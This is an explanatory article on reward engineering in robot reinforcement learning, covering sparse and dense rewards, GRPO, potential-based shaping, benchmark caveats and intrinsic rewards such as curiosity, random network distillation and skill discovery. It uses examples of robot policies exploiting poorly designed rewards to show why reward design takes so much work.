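# Reward engineering costs in robot reinforcement learning, and whether intrinsic rewards can replace environment-defined ones

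## What is a reward in robot learning, and when is it intrinsic?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a number called the reward scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour so that later attempts score higher. Researchers have applied the method to board games, driving and energy storage, and they now use it to improve robot arms that grasp, fold and pour. The algorithm works the same way whatever the source of the reward. For a manipulation task, the reward often comes from a scoring rule that an engineer writes, then rewrites after the robot learns something odd from it. This work is called reward engineering. Intrinsic rewards are meant to reduce it. Software computes them from the robot's own observations, predictions or attempts, so nobody has to grade each attempt from outside.

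### A cube and a container

*Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory cell at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology in Germany, where an industrial arm has to pick up a small green cube and put it into a container. Each time step lasts about a fifth of a second. At each step, the robot receives an observation (a camera image plus readings of the arm's own position) and takes an action, which consists of seven numbers: six small changes to the position and tilt of the hand, and one command to the gripper.

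The policy is the rule that picks the action from the observation. In current systems it is a neural network, and it usually spreads probability over many possible actions instead of naming one. A complete attempt, from the first image until the cube is in the container or the 60-second limit runs out, is a rollout. Each step of the rollout can carry a reward *r*ₜ, and the sum of these is the return:

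*R* = *r*₀ + *r*₁ + … + *r*_T

The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the rollouts the policy might produce. Many textbook definitions of return also include a discount factor slightly below 1, which makes a reward now count for more than the same reward later.

### Sparse and dense rewards

The simplest reward for the cube task, called the success signal, is 1 if the cube ends up in the container and 0 if it does not. This is easy to compute in a simulator, because the program already stores the position of every object. LIBERO, a simulated tabletop benchmark (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), gives each task a "goal predicate", a function that returns 1 or 0 for any state of the scene. These predicates are built from conditions such as On(A, B), In(A, B) and Open(X). The cube task would need only In(cube,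 container).

A real table has no such variable to read, so instruments or people must take its place. The robotics company Physical Intelligence labelled each whole attempt a success or a failure when it trained its π∗0.6 model to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. A formula in *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) turns each label into rewards: −1 for every step before the last, then 0 at the end of a success or a large penalty at the end of a failure. At five steps a second, a cube that lands in the container after 40 seconds earns a return of −200, and one that lands after 30 seconds earns −150. Faster successes therefore score better, even though the label records only whether the attempt succeeded.

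Rewards of this kind are sparse, meaning they don't measure progress until the attempt is over. An arm that starts with random movements will almost never drop a cube into a container, so nearly every rollout scores 0 and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. A dense reward measures progress at many steps. It might rise as the hand nears the cube, again as the cube leaves the table, and again as the cube passes over the container's rim. This guides learning, but somebody has to write several more rules and balance them against each other. Both sparse and dense rewards are environment-defined when a simulator or instruments around the robot compute them from such rules.

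### Policies that start from demonstrations

Few projects in this field now begin with random movement. People first steer the robot through the task by remote control, and the policy learns to copy them. Liu and colleagues supply 50 demonstrations for every LIBERO task; the German cell used 245 for its one cube. The training objective, as *RL²-VLA* (2026) states it, is to maximise the average of

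log π(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*)

over the demonstrations, where *a* is the action that the human chose, *o* the observation and *ℓ* the instruction in words. Put plainly, training makes the human's actions as probable as possible under the policy. No reward appears anywhere in the formula. (The same log-probability, computed for actions that the robot chose by itself, is the raw material of the confidence-based rewards described below.)

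Small errors add up when a policy is trained by imitation, since each one can carry the arm a little further from anything in the demonstrations. Amin and colleagues point out that such a policy can at best perform as well as the data it copies. In the German cell, the imitation-trained policy put the cube into the container in 28 of 50 trials. The most common fault, in 8 of the 22 failures, was that the hand never centred over the cube.

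Most of the policies in this literature are vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which map camera images and a written instruction to movements. Developers make a VLA by taking a model trained on images and text from the internet and training it further on robot demonstrations. One VLA, π∗0.6, combines a vision-language model of four billion parameters with a separate "action expert" of 860 million, which outputs joint and gripper commands 50 times a second. Given the instruction "make me an espresso", π∗0.6 also writes out its next sub-task, such as picking up the cup.

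How a VLA produces actions affects how easily researchers can derive a reward from the policy itself. *Trust Your Instincts* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) divides VLAs into discrete-action models, which output movements as tokens much as a chatbot outputs words, and continuous-action models, which start from noise and refine it into a movement. Researchers can read a token's probability directly from a discrete-action model, but the probability of a continuous-action model's finished movement is hard to compute, so they use approximations.

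### Learning from a group of attempts

A return means little on its own. Whether −200 is good depends on what the policy normally achieves on that task. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, handles this with a second network that predicts the expected return, and for large models this network is often about as big as the policy. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without it. The method first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models to solve mathematics problems, and has since spread to robots. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the group's own average serves as the yardstick. The advantage of rollout *i* is

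*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the arm tries the cube four times and only the first attempt succeeds, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. The update makes the actions of the first rollout more probable and those of the other three less probable. A limit on the size of each update, and often a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, keep one lucky attempt from changing the policy too much. Every action in a rollout gets the same advantage, so if the second attempt centred the hand perfectly but lost the cube at the last moment, its good steps become less probable along with the bad one.

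When all four attempts fail, or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. *RLinf-VLA* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discards such groups, which stabilised training in some settings and made little difference in others. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges advantages when nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. With two successes in four attempts, each success has an advantage of +1, while a lone success in eight has about +2.65.

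The division also removes the scale of the reward, which matters for intrinsic rewards. If four attempts all fail, and a graded score used in place of the success signal gives them 0.62, 0.60, 0.59 and 0.59, their advantages are about +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The top failure gets almost as strong a push as the success did in the earlier group. Any reward that varies within a group will therefore move the policy, but it moves it in the right direction only if it ranks the attempts correctly.

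Training works well when the reward accurately reflects task success, which sets a high baseline for intrinsic rewards to match. Zang and colleagues used this kind of reward with GRPO to raise a model's success rate across 130 LIBERO tasks from 42% to 98%.

### What a LIBERO score means

Much of the evidence on rewards for VLAs consists of success rates on LIBERO, a benchmark Liu and colleagues built to study how robots keep old skills while learning new ones. VLA researchers mostly use four of its suites, each with ten tasks. In the Spatial suite, the robot must put the correct one of two identical bowls on a plate, and can identify it only by its location. In the Object suite, the item to pick up changes. In the Goal suite, the objects and layout stay the same, but what the robot must do with them changes. Tasks in the Long suite combine several steps and are usually the hardest.

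Top scores on these suites are now close to the ceiling, and they overstate what the policies can do elsewhere. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) altered the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings, and models that had scored above 90% fell to zero. Some kept grasping at the same spot after the target had been swapped for an unrelated item. Later tests found smaller drops. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven VLAs under 22 kinds of disturbance, including blurred cameras and delayed commands, and success fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a newer model scored 80% across about 10,000 altered versions of the tasks, compared with 97% on the originals. The three tests change different things, so their results do not show a trend. A gain of a few points on standard LIBERO is good evidence of improvement in those scenes, but much weaker evidence of improvement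 in real kitchens.

### Three uses of the word "intrinsic"

Robotics papers attach the word to rewards that have little in common. Applied to the cube, they look like this.

A *novelty* reward goes up when the arm reaches a situation it has rarely encountered, or one that its own model predicted badly. This category includes curiosity methods and methods that reward varied behaviour. The reward doesn't depend on where the cube is supposed to go, so knocking it onto the floor may score as well as placing it correctly.

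A *self-consistency* reward comes from a policy that can already do the task some of the time. It scores a rollout by the policy's confidence in it, or by its agreement with other rollouts. Chen, Yuan and colleagues, for instance, replace the environment's reward *R*_env with *R*_self, which scores each rollout by its resemblance to those in which the policy was most confident. Language-model researchers had done something similar for mathematics, treating the majority answer among many samples as correct.

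A *self-perception* reward uses the robot's own vision or predictions but compares the result with demonstrations. Schaffer and colleagues propose using the policy's own image encoder to score the final camera image by its closeness to the final images of successful demonstrations. They acknowledge that "the task remains specified by people", and they have not yet trained a policy with this reward.

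### Is there a real line between intrinsic and extrinsic?

The novelty sense of "intrinsic" is the closest to psychology. In 1950 Harlow described rhesus monkeys that worked for hours at mechanical puzzles with no food or other external reward, and he attributed this to an intrinsic drive. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) examined what the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards could mean in a computer program and concluded that there is no hard line.

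Intrinsic and extrinsic rewards can't be distinguished by whether they come from inside or outside the animal. All of an animal's reward signals arise within the animal. Food is the standard example of an extrinsic reward, yet how rewarding it is depends on hunger, an internal state. The monkeys' interest in the puzzle depended on the puzzle, an external object.

Singh and colleagues put an evolutionary account in its place. Let a fitness function *F* grade an agent's whole life, and let a designer search for the reward function *r* under which a learning agent ends up with the highest expected fitness:

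*r*\* = the *r* that maximises E[*F*(*h*)], where *h* is the life history of an agent that learns from *r*

The best *r* need not equal *F*. An agent with a short life or a poor model of its world may do better by learning from a different reward. In one of their experiments, a simulated bird hunts for worms in a small grid of dead-end corridors. It cannot see a worm until it stands on the same square, and whenever it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. When rewarded only for eating, the bird got stuck and ate about one worm on average. When it moved at random, it ate about 60. With the best reward they found, it ate 409, and that reward put much more weight on doing things the bird had not done recently (0.989) than on eating (0.147).

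On this account, eating and exploring differ only in degree, by how directly they lead to fitness. The argument holds for computation, because a reward is just a number, whatever its source. The practical difference remains, because the search for the bird's reward required a great deal of grading, even though nobody graded the bird's individual moves. Singh and colleagues found that reward by trying out candidates and counting worms under each. In a companion experiment with boxes of food, they tried 54,000 reward functions.

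For a robotics laboratory, the useful definition is therefore that a reward is intrinsic if software computes it from the agent's own observations, model or rollouts, with no outside feedback on each attempt. This leaves two questions to ask of any reward, namely where information about the task enters and who does the work of supplying it. The information can enter through code, an instruction, demonstrations or checks of success. In(cube, container) is code, which is easy to evaluate in a simulator but hard to evaluate on a workbench, where it needs sensors. The labels for π∗0.6 are success checks, and the labelling work grows with every attempt. Schaffer and colleagues would use 245 demonstrations that somebody has already recorded. A pure novelty reward contains no task information, so the cube's destination has to come from elsewhere.

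Whether a reward is intrinsic is sometimes less clear than the method's description suggests. *Trust Your Instincts* gets its task information from the demonstrations behind the starting policy and from the instruction, which sorts rollouts by task. It also averages confidence only over the steps before the environment ends the rollout, and LIBERO's simulator ends a rollout once the goal predicate is true. If an experiment keeps that rule, a rollout that ends before the time limit has succeeded, so the environment's success check can affect the reward through the rollout's length.

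## Why does a hand-designed reward for a manipulation task take so much work?

In a simulator, the success signal for the cube task takes one line of code, In(cube, container). A dense reward takes far more because the engineer has to score progress along the way as well as the final result, and the learning algorithm will try to maximize those scores. Most of the difficulty comes from how the scores interact.

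### Five terms for one cube

Let the reward at each step be

*r* = *w*₁·reach + *w*₂·grasp + *w*₃·lift + *w*₄·carry + *w*₅·release

Each term scores one part of the job, usually between 0 and 1, and each weight *w* sets how much that part counts.

The *reach* term measures the distance *d* from the fingertips to the cube. A common form is 1/(1 + α*d*), which is 1 at contact and shrinks with distance. Both the term's weight and α need tuning. With α = 10 and *d* in metres, a hand 10 cm away scores 0.5 and a hand 1 cm away scores 0.91, so hovering beside the cube gets almost as much reward as touching it. With α = 100, closing the last centimetre raises the score from 0.5 to 1, but a hand 30 cm away scores 0.03 and gets hardly any guidance.

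The *grasp* term has to detect that the gripper is holding the cube. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) counts an object as grasped when both fingers touch it with non-zero force. A grip on one corner of the cube would meet that condition, and the more heavily grasping is weighted, the more the policy gains from grabbing quickly and badly. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem in a simulated arm that had to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. With the reach and grasp terms, the arm learned a grip that was unsuitable for stacking.

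The *lift* term measures the cube's height above the table. The engineer has to choose which point on the cube to measure, and has to cap the term, or the arm may get more reward for raising the cube than for moving it sideways. Popov and colleagues treated a brick as grasped once it was 3 cm above the table, reasoning that only a held brick could be that high. At one stage they measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to collect the reward by flipping the brick over instead of grasping it.

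The *carry* term measures the distance from the cube to the container. Pushing the cube along the table also shortens that distance, until the cube gets stuck against the container's outer wall. *Scalable Multi-Task Data Generation via Reinforcement Learning for Language-Conditioned Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) prevents this kind of pushing by rewarding the approach to the goal only after the object has risen above a set height, which is one more number the designer has to choose.

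The *release* term rewards letting go over the container. Its weight is the hardest to set because opening the fingers switches off the grasp and lift terms. The arm in the Lego experiment sometimes did not stack because it would have lost the grasping reward before receiving the stacking reward. The conflict is worse in the cube task because the attempt ends once the cube is in the container. Suppose holding the cube over the container earns 0.5 points per step and 200 steps (40 seconds) remain. Holding on earns 100 points, so the one-time reward for release must exceed 100 before letting go becomes the better choice.

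A reward with too few terms can also fail to teach the task. When Popov and colleagues rewarded a robot arm only for stacking one brick on another, it learned nothing from the ordinary starting position. With an added reward for grasping, the arm slowly learned to grasp the brick. A further reward for reaching the brick sped this up, but the arm still didn't learn to stack. It learned the whole task only after they added terms that varied smoothly with distance, both as the arm approached the first brick and as it moved that brick to the second.

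### Stating the task

Some of this work remains even without a dense reward, because someone has to define success. In the pick-and-place tasks that Mu and colleagues used, the object must be within 2.5 cm of its goal and moving at less than 3 cm per second, and no robot joint may turn faster than 0.2 radians per second. Such definitions can still allow methods the engineer did not intend. In a cabinet-opening task, success means that the door is open far enough and has stopped moving. On single-door cabinets, the robot can do this by kicking the side of the door, and Mu and colleagues left those cabinets out of their experiments.

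Stating the task is nevertheless the cheap part. It takes a few lines of code, and the benchmark's developers have usually written them already.

### Shaping without changing the task

Many of the unwanted behaviours above arise because the robot can collect an intermediate reward again and again. Suppose the engineer gives a reward of 0.1 for every 10 cm that the hand moves towards the cube and nothing for moving away. A hand that starts 50 cm from the cube earns 0.5 by going straight there, plus 1 for finishing the task. A hand that swings between 50 cm and 40 cm away once every two seconds earns 3 in a minute without ever touching the cube. The standard example is a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles because its designers had rewarded progress towards the goal.

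Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known faults of this kind to the form of the bonus and gave a form that avoids them. The designer first assigns every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. The bonus for moving from *s* to the next state *s*′ is then

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

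where γ is the discount factor. For the hand, let Φ be minus the distance to the cube in metres and set γ to 1 for simplicity. Moving from 50 cm to 40 cm earns −0.4 − (−0.5) = +0.1, as before. Moving back earns −0.5 − (−0.4) = −0.1. The retreat now costs as much as the approach paid, and swinging back and forth earns nothing.

The general proof is a cancellation. Add up the bonuses over a rollout with γ = 1:

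[Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + [Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*_{T−1})] = Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀)

Every potential in the middle is added once and subtracted once. With discounting, the same cancellation leaves γᵀΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀). If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends, the total bonus is −Φ(*s*₀) whatever the hand does, which is 0.5 for a hand that starts 50 cm away. Every policy's expected return rises by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. Single steps around a loop may still earn a positive bonus, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but no policy can raise its total bonus by looping. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that any other form of bonus may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task.

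The theorem guarantees that shaping won't change which policies are optimal, but not that it will speed up learning. A potential of zero everywhere satisfies the theorem and adds nothing to the reward. The best policy's expected return from each state would be an excellent potential, but anyone who knew it would have more or less solved the task. The algorithm must also use the reward step by step for this kind of shaping to help. GRPO, in the form described earlier, compares whole rollouts by their total reward. If all the rollouts in a group start from the same scene and γ is 1, shaping adds the same constant to every total and to the group's mean, so the advantages don't change.

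Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how the choice of potential affects learning. Their agent, trained with PPO, saw only the squares around it and had to cross a small grid through the one gap in a line of lava to reach a goal. A potential based on the shortest walkable path made learning faster than the plain success reward did. A potential based on straight-line distance made no detectable difference to learning speed and more than doubled deaths in the lava early in training. None of the 20 runs with a bonus for progress and no penalty for retreat learned the task.

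The deaths result from how the bonuses are calculated. The potential is −0.5 halfway to the goal and zero wherever an attempt ends, including in the lava. Stepping into the lava from halfway therefore gives an immediate bonus of about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about +0.12. The bonuses add up to the same total over a whole attempt, and only reaching the goal adds a task reward, so the theorem holds. But an agent that is still acting almost at random has not learned this yet.

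With shortest-path potentials, some runs got stuck in loops and never learned when the map had a wall instead of lava and the view was narrower. Adding a constant to the potential did not fix this, although *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had shown that such a shift can speed up learning in other settings.

The cube task has the same geometry as the grid, although a robot arm is much more complex. A potential based on straight-line distance to the container rewards moving a low-held cube into the container's wall, and one that guided the cube over the rim would require a model of the container. Someone has to supply that knowledge or find another source for it. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a vision-language model as that source.

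### Tuning by repeated training

Few engineers can work out the right terms and weights just by thinking, so they write a version, train a policy, watch what it does and change the reward. Mu and colleagues describe one example in detail, the dense reward for the cabinet-door task in the ManiSkill benchmark. It runs to more than 100 lines of code and has about ten candidate terms, including the hand's distance from the handle, the angle between the gripper and a set of hand-picked grasp directions, the speed of the robot's joints, and how far and how fast the door has swung. Each term needs between one and four settings, for a total of more than 20. In a code comment, a developer questions whether one lower bound of zero "is problematic?" ManiSkill's developers say the reward took them over a month.

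That is one reward for one family of tasks, and no survey has established what is typical. The evidence on how people design rewards is better. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners at two large companies and two American universities, all of whom had designed a reward in the past year. Twenty-two had refined their latest one by trial and error, the source of the often-quoted 92%. Half had been working on a robotics task. Seven had rewritten the reward after seeing the agent exploit a loophole, and 13 had changed it because learning stalled. The sample is small, and the survey did not cover how many hours the work took. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which drew on correspondence with other research teams, reports a similar result. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted weights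 or terms by hand until the car drove acceptably.

Booth and colleagues watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning design rewards. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to eat as often as possible but could not eat while thirsty. Each participant chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward, which consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Participants tried an average of 4.1 rewards, and 53% submitted one that failed to encode the task in at least some layouts of the grid. 97% of participants added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain task reward.

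The participants' most common mistake was to rate how good each situation was and forget that the algorithm adds up the ratings. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and negative numbers for the rest. The ranking looks sensible, but the policy that earns the most total reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. The arm that won't let go of the cube results from the same error. Holding the cube is better than not holding it, but the rewards for 200 steps of holding it add up to more than the reward for one release.

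A reward that works may also stop working when another part of the training setup changes. Using a simple learning algorithm, Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards for the food-and-water task under different discount factors. The rankings of the rewards at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (0.07, where 1 would mean identical order). One reward scored between about 5,000 and 20,000 at γ = 0.99 and between 87,000 and 102,000 at γ = 0.8. This was a toy task, and the size of the effect may not carry over to robot arms. If it carries over even in part, a team that switches algorithms may have to tune its reward again.

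### Measuring the cube on a real table

All five terms of the cube reward depend on where the cube is or whether the gripper is holding it. A simulator stores this information, but the German arm's readings of its own position locate only the hand. Popov and colleagues, who studied the stacking task in simulation, warned that finding the bricks on a real table may require extra instruments. Mu and colleagues suggest touch sensors for the grasp, and cameras with either tracking software or a large vision-language model for the placement. Li and colleagues describe the software that estimates object positions from images as slow and prone to accumulating errors, especially in clutter. The gripper can also hide the cube from an overhead camera just when the grasp and lift terms depend on its position.

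Many teams avoid the problem by training in simulation and moving the finished policy to the robot. They then have to make the simulator resemble the robot closely enough. *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Dexterous Manipulation on Humanoids* (Lin, Sachdev and colleagues, 2025) automates part of this for a humanoid with two multi-fingered hands. The software plays the same movements on the real robot and on many simulated copies with different physical settings, then keeps the settings that best match the real robot's movements. This takes under four minutes. The rewards never have to be computed on the real robot, but researchers still have to design them.

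### The next task

A laboratory that has tuned a reward for the cube must still tune another for a drawer, because manipulation tasks differ in what the hand must touch, in what order, and where the object must end up. Lin and colleagues contrast this with walking robots, where many useful walking tasks can share variations of one reward.

Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks for one robot arm, has had two sets of hand-designed rewards. Its developers first wrote a single reward for picking up an object and placing it, in six steps from "move the gripper above the object" to "lower it at the goal", and made the other rewards by removing the steps that a task did not need. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas et al., 2025) reports that for some tasks a policy could optimise the resulting reward and never reach a high success rate. The developers later replaced them with 50 mostly separate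 rewards. They built each one from conditions that score between 0 and 1, adding conditions until PPO learned the task. At least 45 of the 50 tasks then reached a success rate of about 90%.

The benchmark kept its name, and researchers went on comparing results across the two sets. McLean and colleagues retrained three methods for teaching one policy many tasks, once with each set. These are the success rates, in per cent:

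| Method | 10 tasks, old rewards | 10 tasks, new rewards | 50 tasks, old rewards | 50 tasks, new rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.4 | 84.9 | 60.6 | 65.8 |
| PaCo | 26.2 | 73.6 | 18.6 | 58.4 |
| MOORE | 61.4 | 83.2 | 61.2 | 65.3 |

For PaCo, the choice of reward made a difference of more than 47 points on ten tasks. In published results, MOORE had appeared to beat Soft Modularization by 88.7% to 71.8%, but MOORE's figure came from the new rewards and Soft Modularization's from the old. With the new rewards for both, Soft Modularization is slightly ahead. Part of the effect comes from the scale of the rewards. On the pick-and-place task, the old reward peaked at around 1,200 per step and the new one at 10, and a network that predicts returns for many tasks works better when those returns have similar sizes. There is also some evidence that the new rewards aren't overfit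 to PPO, the algorithm used to tune them, because all three methods in the table improved despite building on a different one.

Recent work tries to reuse the structure of a reward instead of rewriting it. Lin and colleagues describe any manipulation task as a sequence of contact goals (which part of the object each hand should touch) and object goals (where the object should be). To hand an object over, one hand touches it, the object moves close to the other hand, the other hand touches it, and the object moves to its final position. For the contact goals, software covers the simulated object with markers called contact stickers. The reward is

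*r*_contact = Σᵢ [ 1/(1 + α*d*ᵢᴸ) + 1/(1 + β*d*ᵢᴿ) ]

where *d*ᵢᴸ is the distance from fingertip *i* of the left hand to the nearest sticker meant for that hand, and *d*ᵢᴿ is the same for the right. With four fingertips on each hand, the sum reaches 8 when all of them are touching stickers. The formula is the reach term from the cube task, repeated for every finger. People still decide where each hand should touch the object and where the object should go, and they still choose α and β.

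Li and colleagues built on this idea with four reward terms, which cover the hand's pose, contact, the object's goal and the arm's return to rest. They used the same scaling factors for lifting a box, picking and placing several objects, and putting an object in a drawer, and matched the success rates of rewards tuned for each task. This removes much of the weight-tuning, but a person must still describe the task by specifying a starting hand pose for each object and where the object should end up.

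Mu and colleagues let training produce the dense part. For the cabinet door, a person writes two yes-or-no checks, whether the robot has grasped the handle and whether the door is open far enough, in seven lines of code with one setting. The benchmark's own success check serves as the third. For each stage *k*, a small network learns to tell rollouts that got past the stage from rollouts that did not, and the reward becomes

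*R* = *k* + ⅓ tanh(score from the network for stage *k*)

The tanh function keeps the added part between −⅓ and +⅓, so any state in a later stage scores higher than any state in an earlier one. The learned rewards worked on objects that they had not been trained on, and for picking and placing and for turning taps they did about as well as the human-written rewards. With the success check alone and no intermediate stages, the learned reward failed to train policies on new objects. (Eureka and similar systems hand the writing of reward code to a language model instead.)

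### When a success signal is enough

Much of this labour is avoidable when the policy already succeeds some of the time and the simulator exposes object positions. The success signal then takes almost no work to define, and GRPO needs only some variation in reward within each group of attempts. The imitation-trained policy in the German cell succeeded in 56% of attempts. At that rate, about 99% of groups of eight would contain at least one success and one failure. At a success rate of 1%, fewer than 8% of groups would contain a success, and the policy would learn nothing from the rest.

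Popov and colleagues found the same dependence with the Lego bricks. The arm had learned nothing from the success signal when attempts began at the ordinary starting position. The same signal was enough when attempts began at random points along the path of a controller that could already stack. Every run then learned the task within a million steps, equivalent to less than an hour on 16 robots, compared with up to ten million steps using shaped rewards and ordinary starts. Starting some attempts with the brick already in the gripper was not enough. The existing controller provided the prior knowledge in place of a dense reward, much as demonstrations do in current VLA training.

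A dense reward can still help a policy that is already partly trained. When Mu and colleagues fine-tuned such a policy on new objects, their learned dense reward did best, while a reward that only counted completed stages gave results that varied widely between runs. But the effort of building a dense reward is much harder to justify now than when robots started from random movement. Zang and colleagues, for example, achieved their gain on LIBERO by training on task success.

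The success signal also takes work to obtain on a real table, as the labels for π∗0.6 did, but checking once per attempt is far less work than tracking the cube at every step.

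## What can a robot learn from rewards for novelty and varied behaviour alone?

Even a reward that only checks for success once per attempt requires someone to define success. Rewards for novelty and varied behaviour don't need this definition, so the same code can be used whether the task is to pick up a cube or open a drawer. Researchers developed the main methods between 2017 and 2023, largely on video games and simulated mazes. These methods have proved useful for collecting experience in manipulation, but the successful projects described below all add a goal or a task reward at some point.

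### Novelty as prediction error

The simplest novelty reward is 1/√*n* for the robot's *n*th visit to a state. The arm earns 1 the first time the cube lands on the floor, 0.5 the fourth time and 0.1 the hundredth time. Counting visits works on a small grid, but a robot with a camera almost never receives exactly the same image twice, so nearly every count would stay at 1.

Prediction error is the usual substitute. A network trained on the robot's past experience tends to predict unfamiliar events less accurately than familiar ones, so its error roughly measures novelty. Researchers call this kind of reward curiosity. The obvious version predicts every pixel of the next camera image. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) illustrate its weakness with leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict where each leaf will be, so the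 error stays high and the agent keeps earning reward for watching something irrelevant.

Their method predicts a compressed description of the image instead. An encoder φ turns each image into a list of 288 numbers. An *inverse model* receives the encodings of two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training the encoder on this guess makes it keep whatever the agent's actions affect, such as the gripper or a cube it is pushing, and gives it no reason to keep the leaves. A *forward model* then receives the current encoding and the action, and predicts the next encoding. The reward is its squared error,

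*r*ₜ = (η/2) ‖φ̂(*s*ₜ₊₁) − φ(*s*ₜ₊₁)‖²

where φ̂ is the prediction and η sets the scale.

Pathak and colleagues tested a curiosity reward in a maze from the game Doom, where the only task reward came from finding a vest about 270 steps away. The standard algorithm never found the vest. With curiosity added, the algorithm learned to find the vest every time, even when they replaced 40% of the image with white noise. From a starting point 350 steps away, it succeeded in about two-thirds of the training runs.

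Random network distillation (RND), which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, needs no model of what happens next. One network, *f*, has random weights that never change. A second network, *f̂*, learns to copy the first network's outputs on the observations *x* that the agent has collected. The reward is the copying error:

*r* = ‖*f̂*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)‖²

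The copy matches the random network accurately on inputs like those it has trained on and poorly elsewhere. RND uses only this difference in accuracy, so the random network's outputs do not need to mean anything. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, agents trained on the game score plus RND averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for agents trained on the score alone and 4,753 for humans. Agents trained on RND without the score still found more than half of the rooms.

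### When noise holds the agent's attention

A prediction can be wrong even in a familiar situation because the outcome is random, the model is too simple or lacks information, or training failed to find a good predictor. An agent rewarded for prediction error can collect reward indefinitely by staying near a source of randomness. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after the standard thought experiment of a television showing static.

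The inverse model filters out noise the agent cannot affect, but not noise it can trigger. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, put a television in a virtual maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some runs eventually reached the goal reliably. A robot arm can trigger similar noise by dropping a cube that bounces differently each time.

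Noise can also come from how the agent's actions take effect. In the RND experiments, the games sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation averaged 400 points in Montezuma's Revenge. It ended up walking back and forth between two rooms, because near the doorway it could never predict whether one more step would take it across.

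RND avoids this trap because the random network always gives the same output for the same image. Static is still a problem, since each frame is a new image. In the maze experiments of *Beyond Surprise* (2023), a television attracted RND agents too. The paper's remedy adds a memory of past surprises and rewards only surprises that differ from them. It was the only novelty method tested there that beat using no novelty reward, by a small margin (0.9 against 0.85).

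An older idea is to reward improvement in the model's predictions instead of their error. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces it to 1991. If an older copy of the model and the current model both have an error of 1.0 on static, the reward is 0. If the error for a tipping cube has fallen from 0.6 to 0.4, the reward is 0.2. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody had a computationally feasible way to measure this progress. Recent methods approximate it. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes one that compares the current model with a slowly updated copy, and another that learns how much error to expect and rewards departures from that baseline.

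Even with a perfect noise filter, a robot would still have much to learn that is irrelevant to the task, such as how the cube slides on every part of the table. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) calls this the curse of curiosity. The environment usually contains far more information than an agent could gather, so an agent that seeks all of it may spend its lifetime learning irrelevant facts.

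### Skills that differ from one another

Skill discovery rewards a policy for having several distinct behaviours. The best-known method is DIAYN, named after the paper *Diversity is All You Need* (2018). Before each rollout, the software draws a label *z*, say a number from 1 to 4, and gives it to the policy as an extra input. The policy's behaviour under one label is a skill. A second network, the discriminator *q*, looks at the state and guesses the label. The reward is

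*r* = log *q*(*z* | *s*) − log *p*(*z*)

where *p*(*z*) is the probability of drawing that label, here 0.25. If the discriminator gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the reward is log(0.9/0.25), or about 1.28. If it can only guess, the reward is 0. The maximum is log 4, about 1.39.

On average, this reward approximates the mutual information between skill and state:

*I*(*S*; *Z*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *S*)

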